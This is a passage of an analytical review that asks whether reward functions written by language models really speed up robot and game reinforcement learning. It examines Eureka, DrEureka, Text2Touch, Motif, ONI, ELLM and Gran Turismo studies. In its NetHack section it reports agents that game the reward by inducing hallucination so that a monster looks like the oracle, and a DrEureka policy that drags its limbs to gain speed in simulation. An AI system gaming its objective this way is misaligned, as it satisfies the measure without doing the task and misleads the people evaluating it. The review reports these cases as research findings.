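A learning curve averaged over tasks can't establish a speed-up. If two rewards teach an easy task equally quickly, but only one ever teaches a hard task, that reward will have the higher average curve even though it taught the easy task no faster. To measure a speed-up, one would choose a success rate for each task, count the training steps each reward needs to reach it, and report separately the tasks on which one reward never does. *RF-Agent* (2026) similarly describes its rewards as training policies efficiently on these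 tasks, but the advantage it reports is a higher final success rate.

The curves also exclude the search. Ma and colleagues report that one search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 data-centre graphics processors. That is at most 192 processor-hours per search, or 960 for the five searches they ran on each task. Repeating this for all 29 tasks would take up to 145 days on one such machine.

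Eureka finishes 80 policy-training runs in under a day because it trains the 16 candidates in each of its five rounds in parallel. Each run needs at most 8 gigabytes of memory, so Eureka reports that four older V100 processors would also be enough. But a round still took up to five hours on average. Someone who already had a human-written reward could train one policy in that time or less, and would not need the other four rounds.

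Training with hand-written rewards can also take little wall-clock time. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) uses a short hand-written reward to train walking policies that work on real humanoid robots. Rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, and the paper argues that fewer terms make tuning quicker. Its reward worked on two robots and with three learning algorithms. The 15-minute training time also depends on the learning algorithm and the simulator, not just the reward. Still, the result shows that a study claiming its rewards save time should compare them with a simple modern hand-written reward as well as the one supplied with the benchmark.

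Some researchers avoid the long inner loop altogether. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model revises its code after a single robot trial, whereas a system like Eureka would train a whole set of policies. According to the paper, this method adapts to a task much faster and with far fewer resources, but probably reaches lower peak performance where large-scale reinforcement learning helps.

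### Pen spinning

The five-fingered hand in Eureka's pen-spinning demonstration is simulated. Ma and colleagues took the Isaac Gym task in which a hand turns a cube, replaced the cube with a pen and left the physics unchanged. They then trained the policy in two stages.

In the first stage, the hand had to turn the pen to a random orientation, and it received a new random target each time it succeeded. Eureka searched for a reward for this easier task. In the second stage, training continued from the resulting policy with the same reward, but the targets followed a fixed sequence that made up a spin. Reaching every target completed one cycle, and the sequence then restarted.

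The policy trained in both stages spun the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy trained only in the first stage could not complete one cycle, and neither could a policy trained on the spinning sequence from the start. All three used a Eureka reward, so the reward was not enough without the curriculum, a human-designed ordering of tasks from easier to harder.

The experiment did not compare generated rewards with human-written ones. The pen task has no human-written reward, but the original cube task does, and Ma and colleagues do not report what happens when that reward is combined with the same two stages. They describe the pen task as previously infeasible by manual reward engineering, but without such a test we can't tell whether an expert's reward would have failed. The result shows that a generated reward can be part of a successful method for learning a difficult skill. It can't show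 a speed-up, because there is no result from a human-written reward to compare it with.

### DrEureka on real robots

Policies that do well in simulation often fail on real robots, because no simulator reproduces friction, motors and contact exactly. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies physical properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with the variation. Engineers usually choose the properties and their ranges by hand.

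*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gave both jobs to GPT-4. The system first runs a Eureka search, with safety requirements added to the prompt. It then tests the resulting policy in simulations that change one physical property at a time, to find the range over which the policy still works. From these results, GPT-4 chooses which properties to vary and narrows their ranges, producing 16 sets of ranges. The researchers trained policies with three random seeds for each set and tried them all on the robot.

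In the first task, a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. The baseline combined a human-written reward with human-chosen physics ranges, both from an earlier project on fast locomotion. The table shows the results on the real robot, with standard deviations.

| Reward | Physics ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-chosen | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
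| Generated | Human-chosen | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| Generated | No randomisation | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| Generated | GPT-4's, average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| Generated | GPT-4's, best of 16 sets | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| Generated, no safety requirements | No randomisation | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The first two rows give the closest comparison of the rewards, since only the reward side differs. With the generated reward, the robot was 0.03 metres per second faster, which is negligible compared with the spread, though it walked somewhat further. Most of the gain in speed appeared only when GPT-4 also chose the physics ranges. The study did not test those ranges with the human-written reward, so we don't know whether they would have improved the results with that reward just as much.

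Ma and colleagues put the overall advantage at 34% in speed and 20% in distance across several surfaces. On the lab track, the average of the 16 sets was 26% faster than the baseline and the best was 39% faster. The average is the safer figure, because the researchers found the best set by testing all 16 on the robot. If the sets were equally good and single policies varied by 0.25 metres per second by chance, the best set's average over three policies would still be about 0.26 metres per second above the rest, which is more than the actual gap of 0.17.

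The number of trials per policy is not stated. Some of the figures are consistent with three runs in total. For example, distances of 5, 4 and 4 metres give the 4.33 ± 0.58 reported for one variant. But the baseline's larger spread would require more than three runs on a five-metre track.

The baseline policy's designers also trained it to follow many different speeds, but the study tested it only at 2 metres per second. The generated reward asked for exactly that speed, so a policy trained on it should have some advantage in the test. Ma and colleagues themselves say that the exact ranking matters less than whether the system produces usable policies at all.

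For the second task, a LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with three fingers and a thumb, had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. The human-designed set-up turned it 3.24 radians, about half a turn. GPT-4's set-ups averaged 4.67 radians, and the best reached 9.39, or one and a half turns. The paper's introduction describes the best result as nearly 300% more rotation, but it is 2.9 times as much, or 190% more. The average policy dropped the cube after 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed one held it for the full 20. The average result is therefore mixed, and only the best result is a clear win for GPT-4.

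None of these figures measures training speed, and "34% faster" refers to how quickly the robot walks. The evidence on training speed is simulated learning curves for the walking task, with the human-chosen physics ranges used for both rewards. Policies trained with the generated reward learned in fewer steps and reached a higher level of performance, again without a stated factor. Policies trained with the human-written reward came reasonably close when they used its designers' curriculum, which gradually raises the target speed, but made little progress with a fixed target of 2 metres per second. The generated reward therefore probably saved training steps on this task and removed the need for a speed curriculum, but the curves don't include the search for that reward.

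In one timed comparison from the study, DrEureka took three hours, while two standard optimisation methods took 10 and 20 hours. Those methods choose physics ranges by testing successive policies on the robot, and DrEureka was quicker because it trained all its policies in parallel. All three used the same generated reward, so the result concerns only the choice of physics ranges. The comparison did not include a human designer.

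DrEureka also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball. In the lab, loosely tethered to a person for safety, the robot stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for more than four minutes. The task was new and had no human-designed set-up to compare with, so the result, like pen spinning, shows that the method can teach the skill but not that it saves time.

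### A robot hand with a sense of touch

*Text2Touch* isolates the effect of the reward better. Field and colleagues used an Allegro Hand, a four-fingered robot hand, with camera-based touch sensors. The hand had to hold an object clear of the palm and rotate it about three different axes, with the palm facing up or down. The baseline was the human-written reward from AnyRotate, a 2024 system that had the best published results on this task. Max Yang and Nathan Lepora worked on both projects, so the team knew the baseline well.

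The researchers changed only the reward and kept AnyRotate's curriculum, learner settings and method of transfer to hardware. In that method, a first policy learns in simulation with full information about the object, and a second learns to imitate it using only touch and joint positions. The second policy then runs on the real hand.

The table shows the average number of full rotations on the real hand, over ten household objects. An episode lasted at most 30 seconds.

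| Palm and axis | Human-written | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, z | 1.42 | 2.34 | 2.12 | 2.45 |
| Down, z | 0.96 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Up, y | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Down, y | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.78 |
| Up, x | 1.23 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Down, x | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.37 |

All three generated rewards have a higher average than the human-written one, by 19% to 38%. Their policies also held the object longer, for 20.7 to 25.1 seconds against 20.0. This is good evidence that a generated reward can beat a carefully tuned one on hardware. But the human-written reward did better in seven of the 18 individual comparisons, and much of the generated rewards' lead comes from one setting, with the palm up and rotation about the z axis.

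The figures have no error bars, and each reward was represented by only one policy, the best of its five final training runs. Luck in training could therefore explain part of the differences. The generated rewards also went through more selection. For each language model, Field and colleagues ran five searches with their final prompt and kept the best of 100 candidates. They then used simulation results to choose three of the five models for tests on the real hand.

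As with DrEureka, "faster" here means faster movement. Training ran for 8 billion steps with both kinds of reward, and the study does not report how early either one led to a given score. In simulation, the generated rewards produced more rotations but earlier drops, which suggests they put more weight on speed than on caution. The researchers think this made the policies more responsive to touch, and that this responsiveness became an advantage with real sensors, which give smoother signals than simulated ones.

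More recent work provides less evidence on how rewards written by language models compare with those written by experts. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) transferred a trotting gait to a physical Unitree Go2, a newer four-legged robot, but they compared their system with other language-model methods, not with a human-designed reward. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), language models propose formal rules for a gait, and the numbers in those rules come from expert demonstrations. The method was tested only in simulation, and the paper lists transfer to a real robot as an open question.

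### Hours of a designer's work

Saving experts' time is perhaps the main practical reason to generate rewards, but it is the benefit with the least evidence. We know of no study that timed people and a language-model system designing rewards for the same task, with the same tools and stopping standard. The Eureka and DrEureka papers don't report how many hours people or the systems spent on design. Field and colleagues write that generated rewards can greatly shorten the path from concept to working skill, but their experiments measure rotations, holding time and code length rather than design time.

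Even a fully automatic search requires some human work, which a fair count would include. The DrEureka prompt for walking specifies a speed of 2 metres per second, a torso height of 0.34, an upright posture, smooth movement and joints kept within their limits. The final reward has five terms, one for each requirement. GPT-4 wrote the code and chose to multiply the terms together, but a person had already decided what the reward should contain. At least four of the requirements match terms in the 12-term human-written reward.

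The search needed safety instructions in the prompt, written by someone who knew what could go wrong on hardware. Without them, it produced a policy that ran slightly faster in simulation, at 1.83 metres per second against 1.70 with them, by dragging three feet and a hip along the ground. On the real robot, that policy fell face-first at the starting line.

Designing the prompt can take substantial work. On the touch-based task, Eureka's original prompt failed with all five language models that Field and colleagues tried. They changed it to list all of the environment's more than 70 variables with their types, and to let the model set the size of the success bonus and the penalty for dropping the object. They also found that simple task descriptions were too vague and very detailed ones introduced human biases. Comparing four versions of the prompt across five models took 2,000 candidate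 rewards, or 300 billion training steps, equivalent to 37 full training runs. This effort counts as design work, but it should be spread over later tasks because other teams can reuse the improved prompt.

Testing on real robots also takes time. *DrEureka* tested policies from all 16 sets of physics ranges on the robot because there was no reliable way to pick the best one in simulation. In the *Text2Touch* experiments, a person had to put dropped objects back in the robot's hand.

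Generated rewards may still save many hours, especially for non-experts. The best ones in *Text2Touch* used 5 to 12 variables and 24 to 43 lines of code, compared with 66 variables and 111 lines for the human-written reward, which should make them easier to check and revise. A language model can also save labour by reusing existing reward terms. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an agent training a four-legged robot found human-designed terms in openly available code, adapted them to its task and tuned them.

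## What is established about speed-ups in games and grid worlds?

Robot benchmarks usually come with a shaped reward that an expert wrote, but games mostly come with only a score or a goal, such as reaching a certain level. Studies of games therefore tend to compare a language model's reward with the game's own score. Many also compare it with a curiosity bonus such as RND, though neither baseline is a reward that an expert wrote to teach an agent that game.

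The model's prior knowledge is different too, because players have published guides and wikis for many popular games, and language models were probably trained on them. These guides explain which events in the game are good and which are dangerous, which is much of what whoever writes a shaped reward has to work out. They contain no reward code, so this is not contamination in the strict sense. Experts can read the same guides, but success on a famous game may not carry over to a new one.

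### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game first released in 1987, in which the player explores randomly generated levels, fights monsters and collects items. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used it to test a system that does not ask the model for reward code. Motif learns a reward from the model's preferences instead:

1. The researchers trained agents to maximise the game score, in ten runs of 1 billion steps each, and saved about 10 million observations along the way.
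2. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, read 500,000 pairs of the short messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens." For each pair, it chose the message that suggested more progress, or neither.
3. A small neural network learned a number r for every message, so that the probability of the model preferring message a to message b was e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).
4. A new agent received r(message) / N³ whenever r was above the median, where N is how often that message had appeared in the episode. A repeated message therefore pays an eighth as much the second time.

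Agents trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. As in Singh and colleagues' grid world, the measure used to evaluate the agents was not the best reward for training them. The score-trained agents descended the dungeon quickly and met monsters they were too weak to fight, while the Motif agents stayed alive longer and killed more monsters.

Two harder tasks reward the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained with the task's reward alone or with RND never succeeded at these, while agents trained with Motif made clear progress. On an easier version that requires reaching only the second level, agents trained with Motif learned faster than those trained with RND but ended with a lower success rate.

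In the hardest task, the agent must find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. Motif combined with the task's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but its agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations, and then wait until a nearby monster looked like the oracle, which counted as success. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the test to require that the agent not be hallucinating, Motif still succeeded, but less often.

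### What the model knew about NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues chose Llama 2 partly because it already had knowledge of NetHack. When they asked about the game, its answer correctly described the game's history and the player's goal of retrieving the Amulet of Yendor. The answer from an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, wrongly described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

The standard prompt also included advice to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the same advice in its prompts. Motif did well without this advice but scored significantly higher with it. Even the version without it included the game's name and an instruction to recall the game's goal, so neither version tests what the model could do in a game that its training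 data didn't cover.

### The cost of asking the model

Motif's comparison leaves out the work done before the final agent starts training. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) put the extra experience at 1 billion steps and say that labelling can take several days of GPU time. But Klissarov and colleagues describe the data as coming from ten runs totalling 10 billion steps. They used the same data for every task, so this work can be shared across tasks.

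The data also came from agents trained on the game score, a fairly dense reward. Someone with only a sparse reward for their task would not have such agents. This may matter less than it seems, because Motif's performance hardly fell when Klissarov and colleagues removed the observations from higher-scoring episodes.

Zheng and colleagues' system, ONI, avoids the separate dataset by labelling messages while the agent trains. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, runs on its own graphics processor and labels what it can. Over 2 billion steps it labelled about 810,000 messages. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels:

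- A lookup table pays the agent for any message that the model has called helpful.
- A classifier learns to predict these labels, so that it can also judge new messages.
- A ranking model learns from pairs of messages, as in Motif.

The classifier matched Motif on every task except finding the oracle, and the lookup table often did nearly as well. Agents trained only on the task's reward learned reasonably well when that reward was the game score, but failed completely on the three tasks with sparse rewards.

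ONI is the only one of these game studies to measure how much the language model slows training. Without it, the software ran about 32,000 game steps per second. The lookup table reduced this to 30,000 and the classifier to 26,000. At those speeds, 2 billion steps take about 17, 19 and 21 hours. The extra processor for the language model more than doubles the total processor time, but the agent could probably learn from far fewer labels. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one label in 100, the classifier did about as well as before, although the lookup table did much worse.

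A much simpler baseline rewards the agent when the words in a message resemble those in a written goal. It uses ready-made word vectors and doesn't call a language model for each observation. With a bonus for messages not yet seen in the episode, it matched or nearly matched Motif and ONI on the main tasks, but without the bonus it failed completely. Motif also needs a penalty for repetition, because agents trained without it got stuck chasing items they could not use.

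The repeat penalty can't fully explain Motif's results, because Klissarov and colleagues found that a version giving every message the same value was not competitive. But word matching came close enough to the language model to suggest that an agent needs only a rough idea of which messages are good in the early part of NetHack. The language model had a clear advantage when the goal contained a negation. Word matching trained nearly identical agents for "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and the reverse, while ONI's agents behaved differently for the two goals.

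Neither study compared its system with an experienced player's list of good messages. ONI's lookup table is the same kind of list, but written by a model. Zheng and colleagues attribute its success to a few positive messages that recur early in the game, so an expert could probably write a useful version quickly.

### Crafter and Minecraft

In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tested ELLM on Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. At each step, the language model Codex generates goals, such as chopping a nearby tree, from a description of the scene. A second, smaller model compares each goal with a description of what the agent just did, and the agent receives a reward if the two are similar enough. Repeating a goal already achieved in the episode brings no further reward.

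Du and colleagues judged 64.9% of the goals Codex suggested to be sensible, suited to the situation and possible in Crafter. Crafter was new when Codex appeared, but it resembles Minecraft, which was already famous, so much of the knowledge behind these goals could have come from Minecraft guides.

Du and colleagues changed Crafter in ways that affect how their result should be interpreted. The original game has a general "do" action, which attacks a zombie or eats a plant depending on what is in front of the agent. They replaced it with specific verb-noun combinations, including useless ones such as eating a zombie. All methods had the same actions, but the change made common sense more useful. They also made enemies easier to defeat and reduced the materials needed to build a table.

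The baselines were curiosity and novelty methods, versions of ELLM with parts removed, and an "oracle" trained on the game's true achievements. ELLM unlocked about six achievements per episode during exploration, and the oracle about nine. The oracle was rewarded using the measure of success itself, not an expert's shaped reward, so ELLM did worse than training directly on the score. However, ELLM worked without access to that score, which is useful when no score exists.

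Achievements per episode also don't reflect how much computation the models need. Zheng and colleagues found ELLM's design impractical for NetHack, where it would need billions of model calls. Even the smaller model that compares descriptions would have slowed training from 28,000 steps per second to 1,400. Two billion steps would then take about 17 days instead of 20 hours.

In Minecraft, *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has a language model write reward code, as Eureka does. A second component reviews the code, and a third analyzes failed attempts and suggests changes. In the paper's example, an agent looking for diamonds dies in lava, the system adds a penalty for touching lava, and the next agent turns away from it. This shows how feedback from failed attempts can fix a reward, but any Minecraft player would have known to add that penalty.

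### Generated potentials in grid worlds

In potential-based shaping, a language model can supply the potential instead of the whole reward. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) asked a model for a plan and turned it into a potential. They tested two kinds of plan.

On small grids from the BabyAI suite, including DoorKey, the plan was a list of moves, and the potential was higher for moves on the list. On three larger grids, called Household, Mario and MineCraft, the plan was a list of subgoals, such as picking up a key and opening a door. The potential Φ(s) was the number of subgoals reached, and the added reward was

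Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the agent received 1 each time it completed a subgoal. (This formula lacks the discount factor, which was 0.99 in training, so the guarantee about optimal policies does not strictly apply.)

Bhambri and colleagues asked four language models for move-by-move plans on three small grids. When the models had to write the whole plan at once, they produced a working one in only two of the 12 combinations of model and grid. The researchers then added a verifier, a program that checks moves against the grid's rules and rejects impossible ones. With the verifier, the models found plans in eight combinations, but only GPT-3.5 solved DoorKey. Lists of subgoals were easier to produce, and one model, Claude Haiku, wrote complete lists for all three larger grids without a verifier.

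The researchers then trained agents with and without the shaping, five runs each. The learning curves show a large speed-up on the 5×5 DoorKey grid, a smaller one on a grid with lava, and almost none in an empty room. On the larger grids, agents learned much faster with complete lists of subgoals than without shaping, and even a single correct subgoal helped. The paper gives no speed-up factor for any of these tasks.

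On the larger grids, the shaping may not explain the whole gain. The agent started by choosing all its moves at random and gradually became less random. According to the paper's appendix, randomness fell by 0.5% whenever the agent reached a subgoal in the model's plan and by 5% whenever it reached the final goal. An agent without a plan would have had no subgoals to reach, so it may have kept moving at random for longer. A fair test would reduce randomness on the same schedule for both agents.

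The learning curves exclude the model calls used to produce a plan, but this hardly matters here. On the BabyAI grids, the study allowed at most 30 steps per plan and ten corrections per step, or at most about 330 short calls. These all take place before training starts, and the agent then trains for a million steps.

### Why beating no shaping says little about experts

Bhambri and colleagues compared their potentials with no shaping and with potentials from incomplete plans. They included neither a potential written by a person, such as one based on distance to the goal, nor a plan from a conventional planning program.

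A plan from a standard planner or a person would have been a strong competitor. In the larger grids, the prompt contained a formal description of every subgoal and what had to come before it. In Mario, there were only five actions: go down the tube, pick up each of two keys, climb the ladder and unlock the door. A standard planner can solve such a problem almost instantly, and a person can solve it by reading the list. The resulting potential would be the same as the one from a complete language-model plan, so the agent would learn equally fast. The speed-up therefore measures the value of counting subgoals, regardless of whether a language model, a planner or a person lists them.

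Bhambri and colleagues point out that planners work only in a narrow set of domains, while language models could help in many more. That is a good reason to study language models, but testing the claim requires tasks that planners can't handle. The paper's verifier also requires information about which actions are possible, and a simple search program with the same information could find the shortest route on the small grids.

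Almost any sensible hint helps when a reward is very sparse. Suppose an agent needs 1 million steps without shaping, 300,000 with a generated potential and 200,000 with a hand-written one. The agent learns more than three times as fast with the generated potential as without shaping, but takes 50% longer than with the hand-written one. If the agent never learns without shaping, the apparent speed-up has no limit, even if the generated potential is poor. Wang and colleagues' single-attempt rewards on the larger DoorKey grid likewise beat no shaping but not the hand-written reward.

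The NetHack results have the same weakness. Succeeding where the game's reward and RND both fail is impressive, but an expert's shaped reward might also have succeeded.

### Gran Turismo: a comparison with an expert's reward

Sony AI trained the agent GT Sophy to race in the Gran Turismo games, where it has beaten top human drivers. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined its reward over a long period. The reward has eight terms, covering progress, overtaking, collisions, leaving the track and jerky steering. It is probably a stronger baseline than many benchmark rewards because its designers were trying to win races.

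*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could match it. (Michel Ma led this study, while Yecheng Jason Ma led Eureka.) The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and a filter chose five for training. GPT-4.1 then compared the five agents in pairs, using driving data and video, and a researcher commented on the winner. The search used no benchmark scores.

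The filter was meant to remove rewards that disagreed with earlier judgements, but it needed about 100 judgements to do much better than chance, and each round produced only ten. As a result, each search effectively tested 20 largely unfiltered rewards.

Ma and colleagues scored the final agents in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, with the agent starting last. An agent that spent too long touching other cars or off the track was scored as finishing last. They took these limits from the worst values among five GT Sophy agents, so GT Sophy could not exceed them. The learner also used GT Sophy's settings, and both choices favoured the expert's reward.

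The table shows the results of ten searches with each version of the system. In the second version, the model wrote one reward per round. In the third, a language model's description of the driving replaced the researcher's comments.

| Measure | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-training runs per search | 20 | 4 | 20 | – |
| Searches within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
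| Searches with a better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |
| Distance to the leading car, best search (metres) | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 |

The best of the ten searches clearly beat GT Sophy. It led by 75 metres, whereas picking the best of ten equally good rewards would gain only about 15 metres by luck, assuming the reported spread for GT Sophy reflects differences between training runs. But the other searches included seven that did not beat GT Sophy, so one search is not enough to rely on. Three wins in ten would not be very unusual if a typical search were as good as the expert, so we can't tell from this result whether the typical search is worse.

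GPT-4o's training data may have included a description of the expert's reward, which the GT Sophy researchers published in *Nature* in 2022. The generated rewards mostly used the same kinds of term and differed from one another mainly in their weights. When Ma and colleagues adjusted those weights, almost all of the rewards could be made to closely match the best one. They retrained agents with adjusted weights for two weak searches. Results improved for one search, while agents from the other gained places but had more collisions. Automatic weight tuning might therefore have improved the expert's reward as well.

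This comparison does not measure a speed-up either, because Ma and colleagues trained every final agent for 1,500 epochs, about as long as GT Sophy normally takes. A full run uses a data-centre graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles for about ten days. The 20 shorter runs in each search add up to four full runs, or about 40 days on one such set-up. Three of the ten searches found a reward that beat the expert's, so each of those rewards took an average of about 13 full runs to find, not counting the final training needed to identify it.

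That total leaves out the model calls. Comparing two agents could involve three minutes of video from each at ten frames per second, or 3,600 frames in total. A search that compares ten pairs in each of four rounds could send up to 144,000 frames to the model.

Ma and colleagues write that their system can replace "countless hours of expert reward design", but they did not measure how long either the experts or the system took. The full system still needed a person to watch the winning agent after every round, and engineers had given the game's variables clear names and comments. Ma and colleagues also used the system to train agents to drive in reverse and to drift, two tasks for which no expert reward existed.

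The table summarises the comparisons with measured results. Of these, only the Gran Turismo study includes an expert's shaped reward.

| Study | Main baselines | Expert's shaped reward? | Is the cost of model queries counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, NetHack | Game score or sparse task reward; curiosity bonuses | No | No; labelling comes before training |
| ONI, NetHack | Game score or sparse task reward; Motif; word matching | No | Partly; running time includes labelling, but on an extra processor |
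| ELLM, Crafter | Curiosity and novelty bonuses; true achievements | No | Not in achievements per episode |
| Generated potentials, grid worlds | No shaping; incomplete plans | No; no hand-written potential or planner either | No, but the cost is small |
| Gran Turismo | GT Sophy; a human player | Yes | No; only training time is reported |
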